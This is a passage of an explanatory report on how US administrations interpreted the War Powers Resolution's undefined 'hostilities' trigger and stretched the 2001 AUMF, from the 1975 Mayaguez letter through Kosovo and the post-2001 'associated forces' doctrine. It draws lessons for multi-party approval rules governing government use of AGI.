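# How US presidents narrowed war powers limits by definition, and what that predicts for AGI approval rules

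## How approval triggers work in war powers law and in proposed AGI rules

The US Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973 to give itself a share in decisions about war. The law requires presidents to report certain military actions within 48 hours and to end unauthorized fighting within about 60 days. The time limit applies only when American forces are in "hostilities", which the law does not define. Administrations of both parties have interpreted that word narrowly, and some have continued operations past the deadline without a vote in Congress. They have also broadly interpreted the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force (the 2001 AUMF), which permits force against those behind the September 11 attacks.

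The history of war powers law is relevant to artificial general intelligence (AGI) because some proposals for governing AGI have the same structure. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though there is no agreed test for that level. The proposals would let a government use AGI freely for most purposes but require outside consent for a few named uses. Rules of this kind have existed for war for half a century but have almost no track record for AGI.

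### The parts of a category-based rule

A category-based rule requires someone to get another party's consent, or to stop, when an action is of a named kind. The condition that creates this requirement is the rule's approval trigger. For example, a hypothetical rule for an AGI system in government service might require three officials to approve any offensive cyber operation by the system. This rule also uses multi-party approval, which requires several independent people or institutions to consent before an action goes ahead. Multi-party approval is meant to keep any one person from using a powerful system dangerously on their own.

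How the rule applies depends on the meaning of its category word, here "offensive". Suppose the system enters a foreign network to watch for signs of an attack and leaves behind code that could later disable the network. One lawyer might call this an offensive operation, another reconnaissance, and a third defense, since its aim is to prevent an attack. A drafter can define "offensive", but lawyers can also disagree about the words in the definition.

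The rule names three approvers but does not say who decides whether a given operation triggers the approval requirement. That decision will probably fall to the official in charge of the operation or a lawyer on the same staff, who learns the facts first and usually wants the operation to proceed. If that person decides that approval is not required, the approvers never review the operation, and their independence makes no difference.

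The one-sentence rule does not specify what the system should do if nobody decides whether a cyber operation is offensive. The system could refuse every cyber operation until someone either classifies it as non-offensive or obtains the three approvals, or it could go ahead unless someone objects. The choice matters under a leader who prefers not to ask, because if nobody says anything, the first design blocks the operation and the second allows it.

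### What the Constitution divides and what it leaves open

American war powers had this difficulty long before 1973. Article I of the Constitution gives Congress control over spending and the power to declare war, raise and support armies, maintain a navy and make rules for the armed forces. Article II makes the president Commander in Chief. The first draft considered at the Philadelphia convention in 1787 would have let Congress "make" war. The delegates changed the verb to "declare", which James Madison described as a way to leave the president able to repel sudden attacks, according to the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *The Declare War Clause, Part 1* (2024).

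Few people dispute that a president may fight off an attack, but Congress and the executive branch disagree about when else a president may use force. In Congress's view, the president may send forces into hostilities only after a declaration of war, after a statute authorizing force, or in a national emergency created by an attack on the United States. The executive branch claims a much broader authority to begin many types of military action on its own. Formal declarations no longer help mark the limits of the president's authority. The United States has declared war on 11 countries in five conflicts, but the Congressional Research Service counts no declarations since the Second World War. Congress has instead passed statutes authorizing force within stated limits, and the Supreme Court accepts these as sufficient.

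Congress's control of money looks like the stronger check. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution*, opponents of the new law argued in 1973 that Congress could already stop any military action by statute or by refusing funds, and that the law would be ineffective without a clear will to act. Supporters answered with a deadline meant to work even when Congress did nothing.

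### The 48-hour report

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution on November 7, 1973, over President Nixon's veto, after years of conflict about Vietnam. Section 3 tells the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities. Section 4(a) then requires a written report within 48 hours, when there is no declaration of war, on any of three grounds:

1. Forces enter hostilities, or a situation where the circumstances clearly indicate imminent involvement in hostilities.
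2. Forces equipped for combat enter a foreign nation's territory, airspace or waters, except for deployments that relate solely to supply, replacement, repair or training.
3. New deployments "substantially enlarge" a combat-equipped force already in a foreign nation.

The House committee that worked on the bill said that sending Marines to Thailand in 1962 would have called for a report under the territory ground because, although there was no fighting, there was "some risk, however small" of it. Under the enlargement ground, the committee said that adding a thousand troops to the about 300,000 already in Europe would not be substantial, but adding a thousand to the 4,000 at Guantanamo Bay would be. These categories are fairly usable, since an outsider can count soldiers and see whether they have crossed a border.

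Hostilities are harder to observe, and they are the only ground that triggers more than a reporting requirement. The 60-day clock in section 5(b) runs only from a report under section 4(a)(1), the hostilities ground. This makes some sense, because Congress wanted to hear about risky deployments without forcing every one of them to end in two months. But the law does not require the president to state which ground a report falls under. From 1975 through March 2017 presidents submitted 168 reports, and the Congressional Research Service found only one that cited section 4(a)(1). That report concerned the recapture of the merchant ship *Mayaguez* from Cambodian forces in 1975, and the action was over before it arrived.

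A president can therefore keep Congress informed and still leave open whether the 60-day clock is running. Scott Anderson, a senior editor at the legal publication Lawfare, said past administrations habitually left this ambiguous, in the podcast *What the War Powers Resolution Means for Iran* (Orpett, Anderson and Patja, 2026). In 2023 Congress added another 48-hour report, codified beside the Resolution, for any incident in which American forces are involved in an attack or hostilities, "whether in an offensive or defensive ...". The new report fills some gaps in what Congress is told, but it does not by itself start the clock.

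### The 60-day clock

Section 5(b) sets the law's binding limit. The president must end the use of force within 60 calendar days after submitting a hostilities report or after the date the report was due, whichever comes first. On paper, then, a president cannot delay the deadline by withholding the report. Including the 48 hours allowed for the report, the limit is 62 days from the start of the fighting. The American war on Iran began on February 28, 2026, so the period ended on May 1.

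The time limit does not apply if Congress has declared war or specifically authorized the action, has extended the period by law, or physically cannot meet because of an armed attack on the country. The president can also get up to 30 more days to withdraw troops, but not to finish a campaign, by certifying in writing that the troops' safety requires their continued use during the withdrawal.

In the terms of the cyber example, silence stops the action, because the operation has to end if Congress does nothing. A Senate report called the time limit "the heart and core" of the bill. Nixon objected that it checked presidential power without any affirmative act by Congress. Later administration officials asked how the mere passage of time could end an authority that the president holds independently.

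Section 8(d) provides that nothing in the War Powers Resolution grants the president any authority to use force that the office did not already have. That conflicts with some readers' view that section 5(b) lets presidents wage war for 60 days for any reason, as the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025) notes.

The executive branch has not been consistent on whether the limit is valid. The Congressional Research Service writes that every president since 1973 has regarded the Resolution as an unconstitutional infringement. Yet Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution*, an article critical of the executive's readings, quotes a 1980 opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the Justice Department office whose opinions normally bind the executive branch. That opinion accepted that Congress may set a 60-day limit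 as a general constitutional matter, and in 1993 OLC again found the limit constitutional in most circumstances. This matters for later disputes because an administration that concedes the limit is valid, but wants to continue a military operation past day 60, has to argue about what the Resolution's words cover.

The law's wording leaves two openings. First, it does not assign anyone to decide whether "hostilities" exist. If a president sends no hostilities report, the clock starts on the day the report was due, but someone still has to find that it was due. Anderson said in Orpett and colleagues that, as of May 2026, only the executive branch's view of the law mattered. Second, the clock applies to the particular use of force that required a report, but the law does not define when two exchanges of fire count as one use and when they count as two. An administration can therefore treat one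 continuing operation as separate incidents, each with its own clock, which this report calls splitting.

### Removal by Congress, and *INS v. Chadha*

Section 5(c) adds a second limit besides the clock. If forces are in unauthorized hostilities abroad, the president must remove them whenever Congress directs it by concurrent resolution. A concurrent resolution needs a simple majority in both chambers and does not go to the president, who therefore cannot veto it.

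The Supreme Court undermined that arrangement ten years later, in a case about a student visa. Jagdish Rai Chadha had overstayed his visa, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation. The House of Representatives then overruled the suspension, without debate or a recorded vote, under a statute that let either chamber do so. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Court held that the House had in effect legislated, and that legislation must pass both chambers and go to the president for signature or veto. Two weeks later, the Court affirmed a ruling against a provision that used a two-chamber resolution, as section 5(c) does. Justice White, dissenting, counted nearly 200 statutory provisions that the majority's reasoning would invalidate and named section 5(c) as the key provision of the War Powers Resolution.

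Congress left section 5(c) in place and added a separate fast procedure, in the Senate only, for joint resolutions, which do go to the president. A president can veto one to continue a war, and Congress then needs two-thirds of each chamber to override the veto. Just Security calls this an inversion of the constitutional plan, because Congress now needs a supermajority to stop a war, even though the plan was for a majority to be needed to start one.

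Whether *Chadha* settles the matter for war is still disputed. Justice Powell agreed with the result but would have decided the case on narrower grounds, without ruling on legislative vetoes in general. The law professor Michael Glennon argues that the Court could distinguish cases in which Congress exercises a power that the Constitution expressly gives it. Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* reports his argument but describes such a ruling as unlikely soon. The question became practical on June 23, 2026, when the Senate voted 50 to 48 to adopt a concurrent resolution directing the president to end hostilities with Iran. The House had already passed it by 215 to 208. *In Historic First, Congress Passes Concurrent War Powers Resolution* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that no earlier resolution of this type had passed both chambers.

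A White House official told reporters that the vote had "no significance". ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026) reports that the official also said hostilities had ended with a ceasefire in April, so there were none to remove forces from. Section 5(c) also uses the word "hostilities", so even if a court revived it, a president could answer a removal order with the same argument about definition that is used against the clock.

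### Limits and permissions

The War Powers Resolution also tries to limit where authority for hostilities can come from. Under section 8(a), nobody may infer that authority from a treaty or a statute, including a spending law, unless legislation specifically authorizes the use of force and states that it is meant as authorization under the Resolution. The drafters had in mind the Tonkin Gulf Resolution of 1964, a broadly worded measure that presidents and many members of Congress had cited as authority for the Vietnam War. They knew that presidents could stretch an authorization, and they responded by requiring explicit wording, but section 8(a) does not limit how broadly a president may interpret an authorization that meets this requirement.

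The 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF) allows force against the nations, organizations or persons that the president "determines" planned, authorized, committed or aided the September 11 attacks, or harbored those who did. It has no end date, and the president decides whom the law covers.

A president can escape a limit by reading its key word narrowly, and can stretch a standing permission like this one by reading its key word broadly. Critics who ask only for broader definitions overlook that these would loosen permissions as well as strengthen limits. A permission can also lift a limit. The 60-day clock doesn't apply when Congress has specifically authorized the action, so an administration that can fit a new enemy under the AUMF doesn't need to argue about "hostilities".

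The cyber rule would have the same weakness if a second rule let the system do whatever was necessary to defend government networks. An official could then avoid the three approvers by reading either "offensive" narrowly or "defend" broadly.

Definitional evasion, the term used here for avoiding a rule in one of these ways, is a contested description. Defenders of particular readings consider them ordinary legal work, because Congress chose a word, declined to define it, and left officials to apply it in emergencies that nobody in 1973 had foreseen. Anderson, who does not defend the Iran war, points out in Orpett and colleagues that every statute needs interpretation, and he thinks critics understate how far the Resolution has tempered what presidents do. Each episode should be judged separately, since the label fits some readings much better than others. A definition looks like interpretation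 if an administration announces it in advance and keeps to it when it is inconvenient, but it is harder to defend if it first appears around day 60.

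## 1973 to 2000: Congress leaves "hostilities" undefined and the executive defines it

The House subcommittee that drafted the War Powers Resolution replaced "armed conflict" in an earlier draft with "hostilities" because it considered the word somewhat broader. In its report, the committee explained that "hostilities" covered both fighting and "a state of confrontation in which no shots have been fired", provided there was a clear and present danger of armed conflict. "Imminent hostilities" meant a clear potential for either situation.

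Congress put none of this explanation into the statute. Judges and officials may consult a committee report for what legislators meant, but a president can disagree with the report without breaking any law. Just Security, which favors the House reading, concedes that Congress would have had a much stronger position if it had put the same language in a definitions section.

The compromise between the two chambers helps explain the omission. *Legal Assessment of the War Powers Resolution* (Koffsky 1993), an OLC memorandum to the National Security Council, describes two bills with different aims. The Senate wanted to define "with precision" when a president could use force without congressional approval, and to limit such use to 30 days. The House wanted a procedure for consulting and reporting, with a limit of 120 days. The negotiators took the House approach, cut its limit to 60 days, and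 moved the Senate's list of presidential powers into a statement of policy. Even Edmund Muskie, who managed the Senate bill, said the list was not operative language.

Jacob Javits, a principal Senate sponsor, defended leaving "hostilities" undefined. He held that the word took in "a whole body of experience and precedent" without any attempt at a specific definition, as Koh (2011) later reminded the Senate in *Questions for the Record Submitted to Legal Adviser Harold Hongju Koh*. There is a case for this, since nobody can list in advance every way soldiers might come under fire. But if the meaning comes from experience, most of it will come from the executive, which runs the operations, files the reports and writes the legal opinions that later lawyers cite.

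The legal scholar John Hart Ely, whom Koffsky quotes, thought that Congress had avoided decisions about war since Korea, waiting to see how each war played out politically. In his view, Congress passed the 1973 law to force itself to decide. If so, the automatic clock was the most important part of the law, and Congress made it depend on "hostilities", a word it had left undefined.

Javits had also hoped that Nixon would sign the Resolution. According to a 1984 Justice Department overview, Javits believed that the president's approval would make the law a "compact" between the branches. Nixon vetoed it instead, and the House overrode the veto by four votes, so later presidents inherited no promise to read the Resolution as its sponsors did.

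### The 1975 letter

The first dispute over "hostilities" came within two years. Cambodian forces seized the American merchant ship *Mayaguez* on May 12, 1975. President Ford sent Marines to retake the ship and search the island of Koh Tang for its crew, and the operation was over by May 14. A House subcommittee then held hearings on how well Ford had complied with the new law in the rescue and in three evacuations from Vietnam and Cambodia that spring. Its chairman, Clement Zablocki, who had managed the House bill, pointed the State Department's legal adviser to the committee's broad definition and asked for the executive branch's own.

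Monroe Leigh, the legal adviser, and Martin Hoffmann, general counsel of the Defense Department, replied by letter in early June. They first cautioned that "hostilities" had a useful meaning only when applied to particular facts. They wrote that the executive took it to include situations in which American units were "actively engaged in exchanges of fire with opposing units of hostile forces". "Imminent hostilities" meant a serious risk to American forces from hostile fire. Neither term necessarily covered "irregular or infrequent violence" in a particular area.

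This version no longer covers a confrontation in which no shots are fired. The House committee was concerned with the risk that an armed conflict would break out, whereas Leigh and Hoffmann asked about the risk to American troops. Those risks usually rise together, but a strike from a safe distance can start a war without endangering anyone who carries it out.

The lawyers said only what hostilities "included", which left room for other situations to qualify, and Koffsky calls their view only "apparently narrower" than the committee's. But later officials treated the passage as the definition. Koffsky found that successive administrations had held the same view up to 1993, and Koh relied on the letter in 2011 to defend the bombing of Libya.

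The letter is hard to call evasion, because Congress had asked for the executive's view and the lawyers were not trying to save any operation from a deadline. The stronger complaint is about how later officials used it. Just Security argues that it makes little sense to prefer a later explanation from the branch that tried to veto the law to the one the legislature wrote before passing it. That seems right as history, although the legislature's explanation came from a single House committee, and in the Senate Javits was describing "hostilities" as a word that Congress had not specifically defined. The House report is the better evidence of what Congress wanted, but after hearing the executive's answer in 1975, Congress did not amend the statute to reject it.

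### The 1980 opinion

In February 1980, while Iran was holding Americans hostage in Tehran, the Carter administration was considering a rescue, retaliation if the hostages were harmed, and the defense of the Persian Gulf region against an attack. It wanted to know what the law allowed, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) answered in *Presidential Power to Use the Armed Forces Abroad Without Statutory Authorization* (1980).

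OLC accepted the 60-day limit in this opinion. It reasoned that the 30-day extension gave the president enough flexibility in any scenario it could imagine. In practice, the limit shifted the burden to the president to convince Congress that the operation should continue. OLC did not consider this burden an unconstitutional intrusion.

Carter's officials were more guarded in public. They told Congress they would follow the Resolution "as a matter of policy" but declined to say it was constitutional. This may be why Koffsky could write in 1993 that no administration had accepted the 60-day limit. Koh told the Senate in 2011 that the 1980 opinion still represented the executive branch's view.

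In the same opinion, OLC narrowed what the clock applied to. It agreed with the 1975 letter that "hostilities" need not include sporadic attacks on American forces abroad, because the Resolution was primarily concerned with full military engagements. OLC also took the "introduction" of forces into hostilities, the law's wording, to mean an active decision to put them there. It therefore doubted that the president would have to consult or report if troops already lawfully in a foreign country came under fire and defended themselves.

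The drafting history gives this argument some support. The Senate's version would have required a report whenever American forces were "engaged in hostilities", and the final law used the narrower wording. In practice, though, a government can get into a war gradually. It can station troops near a danger, wait for an attack and respond, and on OLC's reading it may never have introduced those troops into hostilities.

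OLC also interpreted the phrase "United States Armed Forces". In 1973 Senator Thomas Eagleton had proposed extending the Resolution to anyone fighting or advising fighters under the direction of a government agency, including the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The Senate rejected the amendment, and in 1980 OLC inferred from this that the Resolution did not cover even soldiers on loan to the CIA. OLC withdrew that conclusion in October 1983, under President Reagan, after reviewing the full Senate debate and finding no remark that supported it. Eagleton had been worried about civilian fighters, and both sides had assumed that the Resolution covered soldiers.

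The reversal is evidence that government lawyers don't simply adopt whatever reading gives a president the most freedom, because they corrected one that had favored the executive. They did so on their own, without a court order, which also means that nobody outside the executive branch could have forced them to. The Resolution still did not cover civilian employees of the CIA.

The Carter administration also used the word "hostilities" to limit its duty to consult Congress. It did not consult Congress before it tried to rescue the hostages in Iran in April 1980. Officials cited the need for secrecy, but Lloyd Cutler, the counsel to the president, said that the first stage of the rescue had not involved hostilities. His explanation depends on strictly separating the stage in which helicopters and troops were on their way into Iran from the plan to free the hostages by force.

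### Four cases under the two definitions

The House committee and the 1975 lawyers would agree about most wars, but their definitions lead to different conclusions about smaller or more one-sided uses of force. The four cases below show these differences, which are inferred from the wording of the definitions.

| Case | House committee, 1973 | State and Defense letter, 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Warships blockade a coast and nobody has fired | Hostilities, if armed conflict is a clear and present danger | Not hostilities, but imminent hostilities if the ships face a serious risk of fire |
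| A drone kills people who cannot shoot back | Hostilities, since force is already in use | Neither, if no American is at risk |
| Two armies face each other across a border on high alert | Hostilities, on the same condition as the blockade | Not hostilities, but imminent hostilities if there is a serious risk of fire |
| A patrol and an enemy unit shoot at each other for an hour | Hostilities | Hostilities, unless it counts as irregular or infrequent violence |

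Whether a blockade starts the clock is a closer question than critics of the executive sometimes suggest. The House committee said that the American naval "quarantine" of Cuba in 1962 would have required a report. But it gave the example under the ground for sending combat-equipped forces into foreign territory or waters, and a report on that ground does not start the clock. The 1975 letter, however, does not exempt every blockade without shooting, because a report of imminent hostilities starts the same clock as a report of hostilities. A fleet within range of an enemy's missiles could meet the letter's test for imminent hostilities before anyone fires.

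Such a standoff arose in August 1976, when North Korean soldiers killed two American officers in the zone dividing the Koreas and the United States reinforced its troops there. In the State Department's *War Powers and Korean Deployments* (1976), the acting legal adviser told the secretary of state why he did not recommend a war powers report. The standoff closely fits what the House committee meant by a state of confrontation, though the danger passed quickly.

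The definitions differ most on drone strikes. The letter's definition depends on an exchange of fire or a risk to American forces, and a remote strike may involve neither, however many people it kills. Leigh and Hoffmann probably did not plan this loophole, since an American attack in 1975 usually put an American crew within reach of the enemy. Ma, in *The War Powers Resolution and the Concept of Hostilities*, proposes to close it by counting situations in which American troops either use lethal force or are subject to it. That would cover drone strikes without treating every tense border as a war.

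Even the firefight is not a completely clear case. If the patrol was in the country to train local soldiers and walked into an ambush, a lawyer could cite the 1975 letter on infrequent violence and the 1980 opinion on "introduction". The lawyer could make the same arguments after a second ambush a month later. The definitions don't specify how many ambushes turn infrequent violence into hostilities, and the disputes of the next twenty years were largely about that threshold.

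### Lebanon, 1983: Congress starts the clock itself

Reagan sent Marines to Beirut in 1982 as part of a multinational peacekeeping force. By late August 1983 militias were firing on them, and two Marines died on August 29. Reagan reported to Congress the next day but did not cite hostilities as the ground for his report. The administration presented the Marines as peacekeepers who were there with Lebanon's consent and fired in self-defense. That description fit well with OLC's 1980 reading of "introduction".

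Although the president had not conceded that section 4(a)(1) applied, Congress declared in the Multinational Force in Lebanon Resolution that it had applied since August 29, and authorized the Marines to stay for 18 months. Reagan signed the resolution on October 12, 1983. The Congressional Research Service (2017) records this as the only time Congress had made such a determination.

Both branches kept their legal positions. Secretary of State George Shultz, whom Koffsky quotes, told Congress that the administration would consider practical proposals for protecting the national interest in Lebanon "without prejudging our respective positions" on the principle. Reagan said on signing that he was not giving up any of his constitutional authority.

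The episode shows that Congress can decide what counts as hostilities, at least for one deployment. But the declaration was part of an ordinary statute, so it needed either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. The statute Reagan signed authorized the deployment for 18 months, nine times the Resolution's 60-day period and long enough to last past the 1984 election. Eleven days after he signed it, a truck bomb killed 241 American service members in Beirut. In February 1984, about four months into the authorized 18, Reagan moved the remaining Marines to ships offshore because of the losses and the collapse of political support.

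### The Gulf tanker war, 1987 to 1988: one conflict, six reports

Splitting began in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. The United States put its flag on Kuwaiti oil tankers and sent warships to protect them. An Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS *Stark* in May 1987, and clashes with Iran began in September. The administration sent no war powers report after some of the early incidents, but it later settled into a routine.

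In *War Powers Resolution Reporting*, a study of presidential reports from the law's passage through 2019, Bridgeman (2020) counts six reports on the clashes with Iran in the 294 days between September 24, 1987, and July 14, 1988. The first three came within four weeks, so they would have fit inside a single 60-day period. The last three came after that period would have ended, and in each the administration told Congress that it regarded the incident as closed, or something similar. If an incident was closed, its 60-day clock had stopped, and the next clash would start a new one.

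Reagan's reports avoided saying whether there had been any hostilities. Todd Buchwald, a former senior State Department lawyer whom Bridgeman quotes, observes that the administration described them as "consistent with" the Resolution and took no formal position on the question. The administration could therefore argue that no clock had ever started, or that if one had, it had stopped when the shooting did.

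The executive had some grounds for treating the clashes separately. Each followed a particular attack or mine, each was short, and almost six months of relative quiet separated the report of October 1987 from the next one in April 1988. A law that counts days of hostilities has to allow for hostilities to end. The 1975 letter had also excluded infrequent violence, so the idea was already 12 years old in 1987.

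The objection is that the mission never stopped. American warships stayed in the same waters to deter the same opponent, and another clash was always likely. Under the House committee's definition, the quiet months would still have been hostilities if there was a clear and present danger of more fighting. The 1975 definition excludes those months, so besides exempting small operations, it let a president treat a long operation as several short ones.

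The United States later described the same events differently in court. Iran sued in the International Court of Justice over American attacks on its oil platforms. According to Just Security, which draws on Buchwald, the American lawyers argued that the court should judge the proportionality of a response against the overall threat from Iran, including a "recurring pattern of attacks", and not against the last Iranian attack alone.

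Both arguments can be true, because whether a response was proportionate and whether fighting was continuous are separate questions, and a series of distinct attacks can still form a pattern. But it is hard to accept that the administration could treat each incident as closed when reporting to Congress and as still relevant when claiming self-defense. If it had told Congress about the recurring pattern in 1988, the case for a single continuous clock would have been much stronger.

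### Somalia, 1993: intermittent fighting

President George H. W. Bush sent troops to Somalia in December 1992 to protect food deliveries during a famine, and reported the deployment to Congress on December 10. The United Nations took over the operation in May 1993, with several thousand Americans still involved. In June, fighters killed 24 Pakistani peacekeepers, and American forces joined the hunt for the faction leader Mohamed Farah Aidid. Fighting continued intermittently through the summer.

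When the 60 days from the June fighting ran out, the Clinton administration said the Resolution did not require a withdrawal from Somalia. In Bridgeman's summary, the administration argued that Congress had intended the clock for "sustained" hostilities, not "intermittent" engagements. This went further than Reagan's approach in the Gulf, where each clash at least arguably started a clock that later stopped. Under Clinton's argument, the administration could acknowledge occasional fighting and still say that no number of such fights would require US forces to leave.

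A defender of the executive's definition can point out that if any exchange of fire started an irreversible countdown, a few gunmen could force the United States out of a peacekeeping mission by shooting at its troops once and waiting two months. The executive had also warned Congress in 1975 about "irregular or infrequent violence", so it was again extending an old position.

But the word "sustained" does not appear in the Resolution, and the text suggests that fighting need not be sustained, since even *imminent* hostilities start the clock. The argument also sets no obvious limit on how long intermittent fighting could continue. A force that fought every other week for a year would be in more danger than one that fought continuously for three days, yet its fighting could still be called "intermittent" at the end of the year.

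On October 3 and 4, 1993, a raid in Mogadishu turned into a battle that killed 18 American soldiers. Clinton announced a withdrawal, and Congress cut off money for most military operations in Somalia after March 31, 1994. Congress used its control of funding to impose a limit that the War Powers Resolution's 60-day clock had not, but it took a public disaster to get enough votes.

### Kosovo, 1999: money as consent

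The NATO air campaign against Yugoslavia over its treatment of Kosovo's Albanians lasted 78 days, from March 24 to June 10, 1999. Aircraft bombed almost daily and Yugoslav forces fired back, so the administration could not credibly have called the fighting "intermittent" or the "incident closed." Clinton reported to Congress on March 26, so the 60th day was May 25, and the bombing continued for 16 days after that.

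On April 28 the House refused to declare war or order a withdrawal, and a resolution to authorize the air campaign failed on a 213 to 213 tie. But in May both chambers passed an emergency spending bill with money for the operation, and Clinton signed it on May 21, four days before the deadline.

In December 2000, some 18 months after the bombing stopped, OLC issued an opinion that the spending law had authorized the campaign to continue past day 60. OLC read the law broadly as a permission, though Congress had never labeled it one. The opinion had little to do with the definition of hostilities.

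Section 8(a) seems to rule this out, because the 1999 law did not state that it was authorizing force under the Resolution. OLC replied that, under the Constitution, one Congress cannot dictate how a later Congress gives its consent, and that the purpose of this money was clear from the circumstances. Koffsky had made the first point in 1993, when he concluded that section 8(a) was valid "but would not bind later Congresses".

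A later statute can override an earlier one, and Congress was free to approve the air war in any words it chose. But it is doubtful that the spending law did so. Section 8(a) governs how officials interpret a spending law that doesn't mention consent; it doesn't prevent a future Congress from consenting. The House had just failed to pass an actual authorization, and members can vote to supply pilots already in combat without approving of the decision to send them. Members of Congress sued over the campaign in *Campbell v. Clinton*, but the courts dismissed the case without deciding whether Clinton had complied with the War Powers Resolution.

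### The count of reports

The best current counts of 48-hour reports come from the War Powers Resolution Reporting Project at New York University's Reiss Center on Law and Security. Bridgeman counted 105 from 1973 through 2019, and the project's *Methodology* puts the total at more than 120 as of July 24, 2025. The project has since added others, including one on Ecuador in March 2026 and three on Iran between June 12 and July 10, 2026, but its page gives no new total. The Congressional Research Service's older count, 168 through March 2017, is higher, probably because it includes the updates presidents send every six months, which the project counts separately.

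Of the 105 reports in Bridgeman's study, only Ford's on the *Mayaguez* cited section 4(a)(1). To find out how often the clause should have applied, the researchers read the text of each report and classified 38 as describing hostilities or imminent hostilities. They used the executive branch's interpretations as far as possible, so the House committee's definition would probably produce a higher number.

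In 17 of those 38 cases the operation lasted only a day or two, so the deadline never mattered. For most of the others, Congress had no good way to tell whether the deadline would matter. Nineteen reports said in effect that the operation would last until the mission was complete, and another gave no estimate. The law doesn't require a second report until six months after the first, which is four months after the 60-day period ends.

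*Reasserting Congressional War Powers* (Ruhl, 2026) concludes from the longer history that the Resolution works mainly as a minimal reporting framework. Bridgeman is more cautious. Through 2019, every major war the United States had begun since Vietnam had some authorization from Congress, including the Gulf War of 1991 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The clock may have contributed to this by making presidents reluctant to start a long war without Congress. Bridgeman notes that the reports cannot prove that it did, and she raises the possibility that after 2001 presidents stretched their existing authorization partly to avoid the clock.

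## 2001 to 2026: An authorization against the September 11 attackers is extended to other groups

Congress passed the 2001 AUMF three days after al Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington, and President George W. Bush signed it on September 18, 2001. Unlike the Kosovo spending law, it states that Congress intends it as "specific statutory authorization" under the War Powers Resolution. The 60-day clock therefore does not apply to hostilities against any enemy the AUMF covers, but the president must still report to Congress.

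### The sentence Congress passed

The U.S. Congress's *Authorization for Use of Military Force* (2001) allows the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against "those nations, organizations ..." the September 11 attacks, or harbored those who did. Its stated purpose is to prevent further terrorism against the United States "by such nations, organizations or persons".

The law's verbs are in the past tense, so it covers a group for what the group did on or before September 11, and the word "such" limits the aim of preventing future terrorism to those same groups. On that reading, an organization founded in 2006 can be a target only if it is somehow the same organization as one that took part. The president decides who took part, and the law sets no standard of evidence and does not require the president to publish the answer. But the president is deciding a historical question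 about who was responsible for a single set of attacks.

The law names no enemy, not even al Qaeda, and sets no end date or geographic limit. Earlier authorizations had allowed force against nations, named or unnamed, but never against "organizations or persons", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authorization for Use of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks* (2007). Including organizations made the new law harder to confine. Lawyers can usually agree on what counts as Germany, but a militant group can merge with another, split or change its name, and someone then has to decide whether it is still the same organization.

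The Bush administration's draft of September 12 was broader than the final authorization. It covered the attackers and those who harbored them, but also gave the president power to "deter and pre-empt any future acts of terrorism or aggression" aimed at the country. The Congressional Research Service reads the draft as letting the president attack any nation, group or individual in the world, for an unlimited time, without returning to Congress. Key legislators objected strongly, and the final text limited this power to preventing future attacks by "such" groups, meaning those behind the September 11 attacks or those who harbored them.

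Congressional leaders negotiated the wording directly with the White House, so no committee wrote a report explaining it. The difference between the two drafts is probably the best evidence of what Congress meant. Daskal and Vladeck (2014), two law professors critical of later readings, conclude that Congress "pointedly refused" to declare a war on terrorism. Tom Daschle, then the Senate majority leader, later wrote that minutes before the vote the administration made one more request, to insert "in the United States and" after "appropriate force", and that he refused. The official record of the debate does not mention the exchange.

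The administration did get a line into the preamble, where Congress acknowledged that the president "has authority under the Constitution" to deter and prevent international terrorism. A preamble grants no power, and it is unclear what weight a court would give this one, but Bush cited the line when he signed the law. The Senate passed the measure 98 to 0 and the House passed it 420 to 1. The House also rejected a motion by John Tierney, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would have required the president to report every 60 days on actions taken under the law.

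### From al Qaeda to "associated forces"

The United States first used the AUMF as Congress had intended, to fight al Qaeda and the Taliban in Afghanistan, beginning on October 7, 2001. The law permits force against organizations, and few lawyers have disputed that this includes people who joined al Qaeda later and had no part in the attacks.

The phrase "associated forces" came from a July 2004 Pentagon order that set up military tribunals at Guantanamo Bay to decide whether each prisoner was an "enemy combatant". The order defined that term to include people who were part of or supporting the Taliban, al Qaeda, or "associated forces" engaged in hostilities against the United States or its coalition partners. It did not specify what made a force "associated".

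In 2005 the law professors Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith, a recent head of OLC, argued that the authorization could cover groups that joined the attackers' organization after September 11, just as it covered individuals who joined later. To determine when a group had joined, they borrowed a test from the law of war, under which a state that fights alongside a belligerent, or systematically violates its duties as a neutral, becomes a co-belligerent that the other side may attack. They cited as precedent the 1942 American attack on Vichy French troops in North Africa, which took place although Congress had never declared war on France. They also warned that a narrow reading of the authorization would let the attackers escape it by renaming or reorganizing themselves.

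The warning about renaming is more convincing than the Vichy precedent, because the declarations of war in the 1940s named enemies and left the president to decide what defeating them required. The AUMF identifies enemies by their part in the September 11 attacks, and a group that joined the fight later had no part in them.

Courts took up the question because Guantanamo prisoners sued for release. One of them, Huzaifa Parhat, was a Uighur from western China who had fled to Afghanistan in 2001 and received some weapons training at a camp where he lived. The tribunal labeled him an enemy combatant because it found that he was "affiliated" with a Uighur independence group that was "associated" with al Qaeda and the Taliban. It did not find that he had fought the United States or belonged to al Qaeda or the Taliban.

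The D.C. Circuit rejected that finding in *Parhat v. Gates* (2008). The evidence about the Uighur group came mainly from four intelligence documents, which described its activities as "suspected" or as having "reportedly" happened, nearly always without identifying who had suspected or reported them. Parhat's lawyers offered substantial support for their claim that the Chinese government was the source of key statements. The court held that neither it nor the tribunal could judge whether the documents' claims were reliable.

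In that case the government's lawyers argued for a closer link than "associated" suggests. They told the D.C. Circuit that the AUMF covered the Uighur group because it had effectively become part of the same organization as al Qaeda. The judges noticed that this theory differed from the ordinary meaning of "associated", but they decided the case on the evidence and did not define the word.

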